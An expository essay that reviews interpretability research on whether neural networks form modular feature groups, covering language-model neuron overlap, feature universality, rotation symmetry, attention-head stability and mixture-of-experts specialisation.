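Neurons do form functional groups in much larger networks. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) studied six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, which rely on different networks in the human brain.

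Each question had a slightly altered version with a different correct answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Han and colleagues scored each neuron by

(activation on the original − activation on the altered version) × gradient

where the gradient measures how much the neuron affects the model's preference for the correct answer. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the difference and also influences the answer. For every task they took the top 0.1 per cent of neurons, and measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either.

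The average overlap was 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. In the smallest model, where each set has 1,311 neurons, these overlaps would mean about 300 shared neurons within a domain and 76 across domains. Clustering the tasks by overlap also largely recovered the four domains, with an agreement of 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

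To test whether the neurons matter, Han and colleagues replaced the activations of one task's top neurons while the model did another task. Accuracy fell by 25.9 per cent on average if both tasks were in the same domain, and by 2.5 per cent if they were not. The replacement values came from the altered question, so they pushed the model towards a wrong answer. When Han and colleagues used average values or zeros instead in one of the models, the damage was much smaller (for formal reasoning, 8.0 per cent with averages and 6.2 per cent with zeros, instead of 32.9), but still concentrated in the same domain.

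The separation depends heavily on how many neurons you count. The last column gives the overlap between two random sets of the same size:

| Neurons selected per task | Same domain | Different domains | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

When the top 5 per cent of neurons for each task are compared, tasks in the same domain share only 1.4 times as many neurons as tasks in different domains. At every cutoff, tasks in different domains share far more neurons than random sets would, partly because the important neurons are concentrated in the same layers. The models seem to have a small, quite specialised set of neurons for each domain and a much larger set with mixed uses, rather than four separate groups.

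Tasks in the same domain also use similar words, which could produce the pattern without any specialised reasoning. To check this, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. GPT-2 got both versions of a question right 77 per cent of the time for language but only 3 to 9 per cent for the three kinds of reasoning. Its neurons separated language from the rest, but the pattern nearly disappeared when the language tasks were excluded. This suggests that the prompts alone don't create the pattern, but the evidence isn't decisive because GPT-2 usually gave the same answer to both versions, so its scores may have been mostly noise.

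Measuring the similarity of the prompts directly is a better test. Clustering the tasks by the meaning of their sentences matched the four domains with a score of 0.39, about half as well as clustering by neurons. After Han and colleagues adjusted for this similarity, belonging to the same domain still predicted more overlap, but the effect was much smaller than when they adjusted only for vocabulary. Shared answer formats might explain some of what remains. For example, nine of the 20 formal tasks are arithmetic, so neurons that help produce any number could count as neurons for formal reasoning.

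### Consistent or specific, but not both

Han and colleagues summed each neuron's scores over all the examples of a task, so their sets could hide a lot of variation between examples. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this variation on six tasks in five language models, mostly with two to four billion parameters. For each example, they selected the most important 10 per cent of the model's parts. A task's circuit consisted of the parts selected for at least half of its examples.

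They did this at two scales. The large parts were attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which are whole layers of neurons. The small parts were the individual neurons in those blocks.

| Parts | Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | Extra damage from removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's |
|---|---|---|
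| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits of large parts were therefore consistent but not specific, while the reverse was true for circuits of neurons. A second method of scoring the parts showed the same pattern, though the two methods often disagreed about which parts belonged in a circuit. Sparse autoencoder features, tested in one model, were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

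The overlap between circuits of large parts is less surprising given how few parts there are to choose from. Gemma 2 2B, the smallest of the models, has 234 such parts, so a circuit with 10 per cent of them has about 23. More than nine-tenths of the parts in its circuits are MLP blocks, and the model has only 26 of these. Two circuits with 22 MLP blocks each must share at least 18, however different the tasks are. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so different tasks could easily use different neurons in the same block.

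The low consistency of neurons is a bigger problem for the idea of fixed groups, because a branch contains the same neurons whatever the input. But it doesn't rule such groups out, because a group can be stable even if different inputs activate different parts of it. For example, a picture of a curve strongly activates only one or two of the ten curve detectors in mixed3b, and a curve at another angle activates others. That family could look inconsistent by Li and Subramani's measure, although all ten belong together and share many of their inputs. The weights could reveal such a group, but attribution scores for single examples might not.

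### When modules appear

The activation function affects whether a network is modular by neuron. Saha and colleagues' softplus networks were, but their tanh networks were not. AlexNet and InceptionV1 use ReLU, which softplus closely resembles, so any groups they contain may well line up with neurons.

Sparsity also matters. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, trained networks with three hidden layers on five related calculations, such as a + b, ab and a(a + b). They added a penalty for large weights, based on the average of

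|w|^γ

over the weights w in each layer. With γ = 1, the penalty pushes every weight towards zero with the same force, however small the weight is, so unnecessary weights disappear. With γ = 2, the force is proportional to the weight. It is 100 times weaker for a weight of 0.01 than for a weight of 1, so small weights survive.

They then measured how far each weight's importance was concentrated on a single calculation. At the end of training, the median score in the deepest of the three layers was 0.28 without a penalty and 0.88 with a fairly strong penalty and γ = 1. Keeping only the weights that mattered most for one calculation preserved that calculation and made the others worse. A penalty with γ = 2 gave much less specialisation. The first layer stayed largely shared even with a strong penalty.

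This fits Filan and colleagues' evidence of clusters in networks with pruned weights. It does less to explain AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained with a penalty of the γ = 2 kind, and whose clearest division is in the first layer. The five calculations also had separate outputs, which gave the last layers an obvious way to divide, whereas colour and edges have no separate outputs in AlexNet. Some kinds of specialisation don't need a sparsity penalty. Han and colleagues point out that their language models were trained without any penalty on the number of active neurons.

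Rossigneux and Haroun produced modules through competition instead. They divided a layer into four groups of neurons and, for each photograph, kept active only the group that responded most strongly. An extra term in the training objective rewarded a clear winner for each photograph and roughly equal use of the groups overall. The groups received no information about classes, but the mutual information between group and class was 0.649, compared with 0.036 in the ordinary network. Accuracy was about one percentage point lower. Similar classes, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a group about three times as often as expected by chance.

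When all groups stayed active during training, with the same objective, they still developed preferences for certain classes. But they came to depend on one another, and accuracy fell when only one was active. This setup is closer to AlexNet, where both halves process every image.

Their ablations also show how easily damage can look selective. They assigned each class to the group that responded to it most often, then deleted that group. In the competitive network, accuracy fell by 22.4 points on the group's own classes and by 11.4 on the others. In the ordinary network, where the four groups were just consecutive stretches of neurons, the figures were 32.2 and 21.6. The gap was almost the same, 11.0 points against 10.6. Any block of neurons matters more for some classes than for others, so a gap like this means little without an ordinary network for comparison. In the next layer, competition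 made a clear difference, with a gap of 18.2 points in the competitive network and 6.8 in the ordinary one.

### Would branches follow these groups?

None of these experiments compares a layer's groups with the way the same layer divides when it has branches. Han and colleagues found groups that separate arithmetic from grammar, and Saha and colleagues found groups that separate one task from another. AlexNet's halves separate two kinds of feature that serve a single task, so a network could have clear groups for different tasks but none for different kinds of feature. Filan and colleagues did measure the right kind of structure, but finding that a network is more clustered than a shuffled one doesn't show whether a cluster contains colour detectors, curve detectors or a mixture.

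The experiments on sparsity and competition also suggest that branches may help to create the groups. Splitting a layer into two halves fixes half of the weights between it and the next layer at zero, which is a more drastic form of sparsity than any penalty. The feedback loop then adds competition between the halves. If sparsity and competition can produce modules in networks that would otherwise have hardly any, a clear division in a branched network is weak evidence that the unbranched version had one.

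A more modest version of the circuits explanation fits the evidence better. The weights of an ordinary network may form only weak groups, with many links between them, and branching may then separate these groups clearly. The enmeshed clusters, the overlap between domains and the shared remainder in Saha and colleagues' networks would all be compatible with this. But weak groups would lead to the same division each time only if they were the same in separately trained networks.

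## Do the same features and connections form in every network?

Weak groups could still produce the same division every time, provided that separately trained networks contain the same groups. The circuits explanation takes this from its first two premises: networks trained on similar tasks form many of the same features, and similar weights then form between them. Olah and colleagues put both into one claim, universality, but it helps to split that into four claims about any two networks:

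1. Their representations are similar overall, so two photographs that produce similar activations in one network also do so in the other.
2. They contain the same features.
3. The same weights connect those features.
4. Those weights divide the features into the same groups.

Tamura's retrained networks are direct evidence for something like the fourth claim, since colour separated from edges in 12 of the 16. But the explanation has to account for that result, so we can't also use it as evidence for the explanation's premises.

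### Why one claim doesn't establish the next

The similarity between two images depends on the distance between their activations, and distances don't change if you rotate all the activations together. Two networks could therefore produce identical similarities for every pair of images without having a single neuron in common.

Two features can also be closely correlated without being the same. Olah and colleagues gave the example of a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs show dogs and another ten show other furry things. If the first detector fires on all 110 and the second only on the dogs, their correlation is 0.95. Yet their circuits would look quite different, because the fur detector needs only fine texture as input, while the dog detector presumably needs legs and a torso. Adding a few hundred photographs of cats would lower the correlation,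 because only the fur detector would fire on them.

Even if two networks learn the same features, their weights can differ. Suppose two early detectors, a and b, have identical activations on every training image. A later neuron that uses their signal can take a, b, or ½a + ½b as input with the same result. The later feature could therefore depend on a in one network and on b in another.

Nearly identical weights don't guarantee the same groups either, if two splits are almost equally good. For example, suppose four features, A, B, C and D, form a ring, and the tie between neighbours measures how much they feed the same later neurons. In one network the ties A–B, B–C, C–D and D–A are 0.50, 0.48, 0.50 and 0.48, and in another they are 0.48, 0.50, 0.48 and 0.50. Each tie differs by only 0.02, but cutting the two weakest ties pairs A with B and C with D in the first network, and B with C and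 D with A in the second.

In 2020, Olah and colleagues described what good evidence would look like. Researchers would carefully characterise several features and show that those features, not just correlated ones, form in many models. They would then find matching features over several layers and show that the same weights connect them in each model. Most later work has compared activations, which is much easier.

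### A comparison of 162 image networks

The largest such comparison here is *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran 162 models on 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and recorded the activations in the layer before the output. They couldn't compare neurons directly because the models' layers differ in size, so they computed a similarity between 0 and 1 for every pair of photographs in each model. This gives every model a table S of the same size.

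They then approximated each table as

S ≈ WWᵀ

where W has a row for each photograph, 50 columns, and no negative entries. Each column is what they call a dimension. It gives every photograph a score, so one dimension might have high scores for pictures of food and low scores for everything else.

To compare two models, they paired off the 50 dimensions of one with the 50 of the other, choosing the pairing with the best total agreement. The agreement s between two dimensions is the squared cosine of the angle between their columns. Since columns without negative entries always agree a little, they also shuffled the photographs 1,000 times and took the level a that only 5 per cent of the shuffles exceeded. The adjusted agreement is

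(s − a)/(1 − a), or 0 if this is negative

A dimension's universality is its average adjusted agreement with its partners in the other 161 models. For example, if s is 0.4 and a is 0.1, the adjusted agreement is 0.33.

| Comparison | Average universality |
|---|---|
| Trained models with one another | 0.196 |
| Untrained networks with trained models | 0.047 |
| Image pixels with trained models | 0.031 |
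| Random noise with trained models | 0.030 |
| Untrained networks with one another | 0.223 |

The pixel baseline uses no network, only the 50 strongest patterns of variation in the raw images. The trained models clearly share something that isn't simply in the pixels, but their agreement is far from complete. The most universal dimension scored only 0.54, compared with a typical agreement of 0.84 when the researchers repeated the approximation on a single model from different starting points.

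The most surprising result, in the last row of the table, is that networks with random weights, in 79 different architectures, agreed with one another at least as well as trained models did. The images and the general design of the networks are evidently enough to produce shared structure when many random networks are shown the same photographs. This structure is mostly different from the one trained models share (the score is 0.047), so training seems to replace one common structure with another. High agreement alone therefore doesn't show that networks have learned the same thing.

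People who looked at the highest-scoring photographs for each dimension found universal dimensions much easier to interpret. They could recognise no pattern in 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4 per cent of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80 per cent grouped photographs by a concept such as food, sometimes together with a visual property. However, dimensions specific to one model contributed just as much to that model's similarities as universal ones did.

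Colour and curve features, which are clearly grouped by branch, are in early layers. Mahner and colleagues also measured universality at three earlier points in each network. It averaged 0.377 a tenth of the way through, 0.349 halfway and 0.243 near the end. This decline fits the idea that simple features are the most universal, although each score depends on the set of dimensions it is compared with. They measured the untrained networks only at the layer before the output, so it's also unclear how much of the early agreement comes from training.

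The first premise is about networks trained on similar tasks, and that condition seems to matter. Among 64 models trained to classify the same photographs, the type of architecture made no significant difference to universality. But 25 networks that shared an architecture and a set of images, and were each trained on a different task, scored lower on universality than most of the other models. Of these 25, the network trained to classify objects was the most universal, and the one trained to remove noise from images was the least.

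This evidence supports the first claim and partly supports the second. A dimension is a way of grouping photographs, which isn't quite the same as a feature that a particular neuron or direction represents. The method also can't recover features in superposition, and it doesn't involve weights.

### The same features in different coordinates?

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) argues that separately trained language models contain the same features in different coordinates. The main evidence comes from nine copies of Pythia-70m, a language model with about 70 million parameters, each trained from a different seed. McCann also trained several copies of a two-layer model with 104,448 parameters to check sequences of brackets.

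The argument concerns the running total that each block of a language model reads from and adds to. Nothing in the design favours one set of coordinates for this total. If you replace the activations h with hR, where R is a rotation, and the weights W that read them with RᵀW, then

(hR)(RᵀW) = hW

and the next step receives exactly the same input. Training could settle on any of these rotated versions.

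To test this, McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one copy of Pythia and used it to reconstruct the activations of the others. McCann measured the reconstructions by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than predicting the average. Between copies, explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 and was negative from the third layer onwards. McCann then ran the two copies being compared on the same text, found the rotation that best aligned their activations, and applied the autoencoder again. Explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

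The rotations were also very large. Their distance from no rotation averaged 31.99 on a standard measure, close to the √(2 × 512) = 32 expected for a random rotation in Pythia's 512 dimensions.

The recovery is weaker evidence for shared features than it looks. In the bracket model, the autoencoder also reconstructed random noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98, as long as the noise had the same mean and covariance as real activations. Lining up the directions in which activations vary most may therefore be enough for a good reconstruction, whatever the features are.

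A better test is whether an autoencoder feature fires on the same text in both copies. In Pythia, the rotation raised the average correlation from 0.01–0.08 to 0.25–0.44. Depending on the layer, 15 to 51 per cent of features then had a correlation above 0.5. Much of the difference between the copies remained after the rotation.

Another result is hard to reconcile with random rotations. McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each copy and compared the directions of their features without rotating anything. In the middle layers, at least 99 per cent of features had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.5, and the average best match was above 0.9. If the coordinates differed by a random rotation, the best match for a direction among 4,096 others in 512 dimensions should have a cosine of only about 0.16. The autoencoders may have started from the same random directions and stayed close to them,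 in which case the matches would reveal little about the language models. McCann treats the matches as real but insufficient, because the autoencoders still failed on the other copies' activations.

The weights are a bigger problem for the circuits explanation. McCann aligned pairs of bracket models by reordering and rotating their parts, then compared their weights one by one. The models gave almost the same answers and shared input and output weights, which McCann had copied from the first model and frozen. But in the worst-matching part of each pair, the mean squared difference between weights was still 0.26 to 0.30, far above the target of 0.001 set in advance. The damage from removing a component in one model also only partly predicted the damage from removing its counterpart in the other, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.69.

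This is the clearest evidence that the second premise can fail, because it shows that two networks can behave alike and have similar activations, up to a rotation, without having the same weights. But it doesn't refute the form of the premise that the circuits explanation of branch specialisation relies on, which requires only the strong links to be similar. McCann's target covers every weight, including those of attention heads that the model hardly uses, which nothing in training would make alike. The measure doesn't separate strong links from weak ones.

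### What branches rule out

Rotations also affect whether a network appears to have groups. In the earlier example with weights (3, 1) and (1, 3), rotating both layers by 45 degrees turns the weights into (4, 0) and (0, 2). Without a ReLU, these are the same network in different coordinates, but someone comparing them neuron by neuron would see two groups only in the rotated version.

A ReLU rules out most such rotations because it acts on each neuron separately. Given the activations (1, −1), it returns (1, 0). If you first rotate them by 45 degrees, you get (√2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). In AlexNet and InceptionV1, where ReLUs follow the convolutions, you can generally reorder or rescale neurons without changing what the network computes, but you can't freely rotate them. McCann's result therefore applies less to the neurons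 of these networks than to the running total in a language model.

Branches further limit how a layer's filters can be mixed or reordered without changing the next layer's neurons. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, 48 in each half. If the layer had no ReLU and no branches, you could rotate all 96 filters together, with 96 × 95/2 = 4,560 independent angles. Branches would reduce this to 2 × 48 × 47/2 = 2,256 angles, because mixing the halves would generally require weights that the design fixes at zero. With the ReLU, you can only reorder the filters, and the branches permit about one in 3 × 10²⁷ of those reorderings.

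Which features share a branch doesn't depend on how you align two networks. If you swap AlexNet's halves or reorder the filters inside them, the colour filters will still be together. In a network without branches, you first have to decide which neurons or directions correspond, and that choice may affect which groups you find. Retraining a branched network is therefore a cleaner way to test whether the same groups form again, though it can't show that the same weights produce them.

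### How stable are autoencoder features?

If two networks seem to have different features, the method of finding them may be partly responsible. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained many sparse autoencoders, each with between 512 and 131,072 features, on two embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning.

About 70 per cent of the features in a 4,096-feature autoencoder had a counterpart in each of the five larger autoencoders (72.6 per cent for one embedding model and 69.4 per cent for the other). A counterpart is a feature whose direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original. Pairs of autoencoders that were the same size but trained on different texts shared 26 to 59 per cent of their features. Principal components, a simpler way to find directions, had a median overlap of 1 per cent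 and never more than 15 per cent.

Their explanation is that a small autoencoder finds the most common features and a larger one adds rarer ones. They prove a version of this, assuming that each activation is a sum of a few features from a fixed set. A feature can also disappear and return as the autoencoder grows. A feature for words that begin with "a" split into features for "ab", "ap" and so on, which made it harder to find, and then reappeared at the largest sizes. It no longer became harder to find when the researchers let the smaller autoencoders use more features per text.

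These experiments change the autoencoder but not the model, so they don't show whether a retrained model would contain the same features. Peng and colleagues note from earlier work that changing only the autoencoder's seed can also produce different features. So a difference between the features found in two networks means little unless it is larger than the difference between those found by two autoencoders trained on the same network.

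In one comparison of the two embedding models, which had 131,072 features each, about 11,000 features (8 per cent) had a counterpart in the other model with a correlation of at least 0.7. At a threshold of 0.5, the number rose to 27,000 (21 per cent). The shared features were quite specific, such as those for mechanical bearings and trade tariffs, so the matches are unlikely to be coincidental. But the fur and dog detectors in the example above would easily pass either threshold, so some of these pairs could be related features rather than the same feature.

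### Colour stripes and frequency detectors in brains

In V2, the second visual area of the primate cortex, neurons form stripes. One type of stripe is sensitive to orientation or brightness, and another contains neurons selective for colour. *Branch Specialization* notes that these stripes resemble AlexNet's two halves, a similarity Patrick Mineault had pointed out to its authors. They were hesitant to claim a real parallel because none of them had expertise in neuroscience.

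The resemblance is interesting because brains and image networks learn in such different ways. But it doesn't favour circuits over image statistics as an explanation, because animals and networks both receive images of the natural world, and those images alone might explain the division in both.

In a comment published with the article, the neuroscientists Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes suggest that the critical step in how the brain specialises may be whatever first separates its pathways. AlexNet's halves specialise without any instructions particular to either half, whereas many neuroscientists would expect each area of the cortex to need its own developmental mechanism to specialise.

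Mahner and colleagues found that models with more universal dimensions better predicted neural activity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a later stage of vision (a correlation of 0.74). There was no such relationship among untrained networks (0.06). This suggests that training leads models towards something that brains also represent, but the evidence is about overall representations, not connections.

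A more specific test would be to find a feature in networks first and then look for it in animals. Olah and colleagues wrote that finding one this way would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality, and that some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate. These neurons respond to fine detail on one side of their patch of the image and smooth, coarse patterns on the other, which helps find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. They appear in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network. Few people would have guessed that they existed, so finding them in a brain would be stronger evidence than finding edge detectors.

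The closest candidate so far for a biological high-low frequency detector comes from mice. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, describe a two-part invariance in neurons' receptive fields, the areas of the visual scene to which they respond. High-low frequency detectors also have two-part fields, but a neuron only counts as one if the two parts prefer different frequencies. To show that the circuit matches as well as the feature, researchers would have to trace the inputs to these neurons and compare them with the weights in InceptionV1.

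## Do attention heads and expert networks specialise in the same way?

By 2021, designs with explicit branches, such as AlexNet and InceptionV1, had become less common, while residual networks had become very common. Today's language models are residual networks, but their attention heads compute in parallel, as do the experts in many recent models. If the circuits explanation holds for networks in general, related features should gather in these parts too.

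### Three more kinds of branch

After two residual blocks, f and g, have each added their output to a running total x, the total is

x + f(x) + g(x + f(x))

The second block's input includes the first one's output, but this makes little difference if f(x) is small compared with x. If each block multiplies its input by 0.1 and adds the result back to the input, two blocks in sequence give 1.21x, while two in parallel would give 1.20x. If each block multiplies by 1 instead, the totals are 4x and 3x, so the parallel view is much less accurate.

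*Branch Specialization* suggests that blocks specialise in very deep networks because a layer's exact depth matters little there, so the branching matters more than the sequence. It also describes the running total as an easy way for branches to exchange information, and predicts that this total will be unusually polysemantic. This makes features harder to locate than in InceptionV1. Any block can write to the running total in any direction, so you have to look inside the blocks.

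Attention heads come closer to the strict definition of a branch. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a running total for each token's position. A head moves information between positions. For position i, it computes a weight aᵢⱼ for each position j up to and including i. These weights are never negative and add up to 1, and the whole table of them is the head's attention pattern. The head's output at position i is

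Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ V O

where xⱼ is the running total at position j, and V and O are matrices that determine what the head reads and where it writes. The heads in a layer all read the same totals, have no access to one another's results, and add their outputs together.

It matters which attention head a feature is in only if the heads' attention patterns differ. If two heads had the same pattern, their combined output would be Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ (V₁O₁ + V₂O₂), and you could move features from one head to the other without changing that output.

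A mixture-of-experts layer contains several small networks, the experts, and a router that scores them for each token and selects a few. The layer's output is

Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is its weight from the router, which is zero for the experts not selected. The language model gpt-oss-20b selects 4 of 32 experts in each layer, and OLMoE-1B-7B selects 8 of 64. *MoE Lens* (2026) traces expert specialisation back to the branches of AlexNet and InceptionV1. But those branches process every image, whereas an expert learns only from the tokens it receives.

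| Part | Inputs it processes | How its output joins the others |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 path | All | Stacked side by side |
| Residual block | All | Added to a running total that later blocks read |
| Attention head | All, combined by its own attention pattern | Added to the running total |
| Expert | Only tokens that the router sends to it | Weighted by the router, then added |

Because of the router, an expert can specialise in two senses. It may receive only certain kinds of token, or its neurons may represent only certain kinds of feature, and one can happen without the other.

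### Do the same attention heads return?

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 26 architectures, counting the same design with a different training method as a separate architecture. They trained each of the 24 small models, which had two, four or eight layers, 50 times from different seeds. They trained the other two, both versions of GPT-2 small (12 layers of 12 heads), five times each.

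To compare two heads from different networks, they ran both networks on the same 100 prompts and averaged the cosine similarity of the heads' attention patterns over the prompts. The similarity is 1 if the patterns are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. For each head, they then found the most similar head in the same layer of every other network and averaged these best scores. The result doesn't depend on how the heads are numbered.

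In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, the average score fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. Early and late layers were more stable than middle ones, and the drop in the middle was larger in deeper models. When the researchers allowed a head to match heads in any layer, most of the best matches came from the same depth.

A score of 0.70 sounds like a fairly good match, but Bali and colleagues don't report what unrelated heads would score. The score would not be zero. Suppose one head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far, and another always attends to the first token. For a prompt of n tokens, their similarity is

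√((1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)/n)

The similarity score for the two heads is 0.68 with five tokens and 0.30 with 50, although the heads do quite different things. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as they lengthened the prompts from 5 to 50 tokens. Some of that fall could come from the effect of prompt length on the score rather than from differences between the networks.

Taking the best match raises the chance score further. If a head's similarity to unrelated heads were spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.6, the average would be 0.40, but the best of eight would average 0.56. A better baseline would be each head's best match among the other heads in its own layer of the same network. Bali and colleagues did measure average similarity within layers, and found that heads were most alike in the early and late layers. These are also the most stable layers, so stability is highest where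 a head would most easily find a good match by chance.

The score also doesn't require one-to-one matches. Suppose a layer in one network has seven heads that attend to the previous token and one that attends to the first token, while a layer in another network has one previous-token head and seven first-token heads. Every head would have a perfect match, even though the two layers have very different proportions of each kind. The score measures whether a kind of head exists in both networks, which is only part of what recurrence means.

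Training with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, made heads more stable in the deeper models and in models with only attention layers. It hardly changed how well the models predicted text. The comparison for GPT-2 small doesn't isolate the effect of weight decay, because the version with weight decay also had twice the learning rate.

Weight decay might make the same heads form more reliably, but it could also make all heads more alike. A head computes its attention pattern from its query and key matrices, and if their weights are small, it spreads its attention almost evenly. In all 18 architectures with more than two layers, the layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable, which fits both interpretations. Measuring how similar the heads are within networks trained with and without weight decay would help distinguish the two interpretations.

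The running total was more stable across seeds than the heads were, but Bali and colleagues measured its similarity with a different method that ignores rotations, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. Still, the result is plausible, since different divisions of the work among heads can add up to the same total. In later layers, removing the less stable heads tended to harm the model more than removing the stable ones, although the correlations were small and noisy.

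*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracked attention heads that attend to the previous token across different seeds of the Pythia models. These heads formed at consistent times in training but in varying places in the model. This variation matters only if the heads form in different layers, because heads within a layer are interchangeable.

The competition that drives the feedback loop may also occur between heads. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which heads are unspecialised at first and then align one after another with different signals in the data. The model is meant to explain why heads in real networks specialise in stages while many remain redundant. This resembles how deep pathways divide features in Shi and colleagues' linear networks. However,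 the model explains only why heads come to differ, not why one head would gather related features. Bali and colleagues' scores don't address that question either, since an attention pattern shows where a head reads from but not which features it carries.

### Related or unrelated features in an expert?

Experiments on experts come closer to the question of grouping. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, compare two hypotheses about what an expert specialises in:

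- **Domain specialisation:** an expert gathers related features, such as those for anatomy, diseases and medical procedures.
- **Superposed specialisation:** an expert gathers several unrelated sets of features.

The second takes its name from superposition, because the expert is shared between unrelated subjects in the way that a polysemantic neuron is.

They tested the hypotheses on OLMoE-1B-7B and gpt-oss-20b, using sparse autoencoders to find features in the residual stream. For each expert, they calculated how far its router score was above or below the score needed for selection, and estimated how much each feature contributed to this margin. They favoured features that contributed more on tokens the expert received than on other tokens, and kept the top 20.

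A language model then wrote a short description of each feature, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert covered one coherent domain, its 20 features would all be in one cluster. If they fell into 50 equally large clusters at random, they would occupy

50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6

clusters on average. The observed averages were 10.8 for OLMoE's last layer and 11.3 for layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b.

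Lasy and colleagues interpret this as evidence for superposed specialisation. The result counts against experts that each cover a single subject, and some experts' descriptions mix unrelated subjects. One expert responded both to preprocessor directives in C and C++ code and to spices and herbs. But the averages are about a third of the way from random assignment to a single domain, so an expert's features are more closely related than a random selection. Branch specialisation only requires more grouping than chance, so these experts may be weakly specialised.

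Two details of the method make the exact position on this scale uncertain, and they work in opposite directions. The figure of 16.6 assumes that the clusters are equally large. If five of the 50 contained half the features, random assignment would give only about 13.4, and the experts would look less coherent by comparison. The researchers also assigned each feature to at most one expert. If two experts both handle medical text, its features are split between them, and each list may then include less related features, which would make the experts look more mixed than they are.

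A bigger problem with using this result to judge the circuits explanation is that the clusters group features with similar descriptions, while the explanation is about features with strong connections. Descriptions of the curve, boundary, eye and fur detectors in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b would probably fall into several clusters, so even one of the clearest examples of branch specialisation might look mixed by this measure.

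Lasy and colleagues also examined where each expert's tokens came from. They ran gpt-oss-20b on about ten million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile, a text collection that includes scientific papers, legal documents and computer code. A few experts strongly preferred one source, but most received tokens from each source at or below its share of the whole collection. This is evidence against experts that specialise broadly in science or code. It is less informative about narrower domains, because one source can contain many subjects and the same grammar appears in nearly all of them.

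### Why unrelated features might share an expert

Features interfere with one another only when they are active together. Suppose an expert stores two features in the same neurons, and each is active on 5 per cent of tokens. If they occur independently, they interfere on 0.25 per cent of tokens. If they are related and half of their occurrences coincide, they interfere on 2.5 per cent, ten times as often. An expert with limited capacity can therefore store unrelated features with less interference than related ones.

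The strength of this pressure depends on how much superposition experts contain. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, measured superposition in toy models that compress and reconstruct a list of artificial features. In one comparison, a network with six hidden dimensions represented 10 of 20 features, while a network with those six dimensions divided among three experts represented 8. Only one expert was active at a time, so features in different experts couldn't interfere.

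In larger toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions in total, dividing the dimensions among more experts reduced superposition. However, the undivided network reconstructed the features more accurately, because superposition let it represent more of them.

If experts in large models also use less superposition, they have less interference to avoid by separating related features. Lasy and colleagues reply that features in an expert still compete for its neurons, so there is still a reason to mix subjects. They also point out that an expert can represent each of its features cleanly even if the features are unrelated. The two results are therefore compatible. The toy models can't show which features an expert would combine, because their features are all unrelated and occur independently.

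Load balancing could produce mixed experts without any superposition. Without correction, routers tend to use only a few experts and leave the others undertrained, much like the silent branches in Brokman and Gilboa's networks, so developers usually add a term to the training objective that rewards equal use. If 60 per cent of a batch is computer code and all 32 experts in a layer must receive equal numbers of tokens, at least 20 of them have to process code. In a batch with no code, those experts have to process something else.

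Lasy and colleagues give this as a second reason to expect mixed experts, but it is also a reason to doubt that their result shows how features would divide on their own. The effect should be weaker with larger batches, which usually contain more subjects, and OLMoE's batches contain four million tokens. But training often splits a batch across many machines, and each machine commonly balances its own part separately, as Xin (2026) explains in *MoE Pretraining*. Xin cites earlier work in which balancing over the whole batch made the experts of large models more specialised. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) similarly cites a finding that standard load balancing makes experts overlap. The training objective therefore probably causes at least some of the mixing.

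### Many roles or one main task?

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) offer a rival account in *The Expert Strikes Back*, describing experts as specialists in fine-grained tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. They also tested how well single neurons indicated 58 concepts in 12 models, and found that neurons in experts were less polysemantic than those in ordinary models. For each concept, they used the best expert in the best layer and tested it only on tokens that expert received. Both choices could favour experts, the first because a model with many experts offers more chances to find a good neuron.

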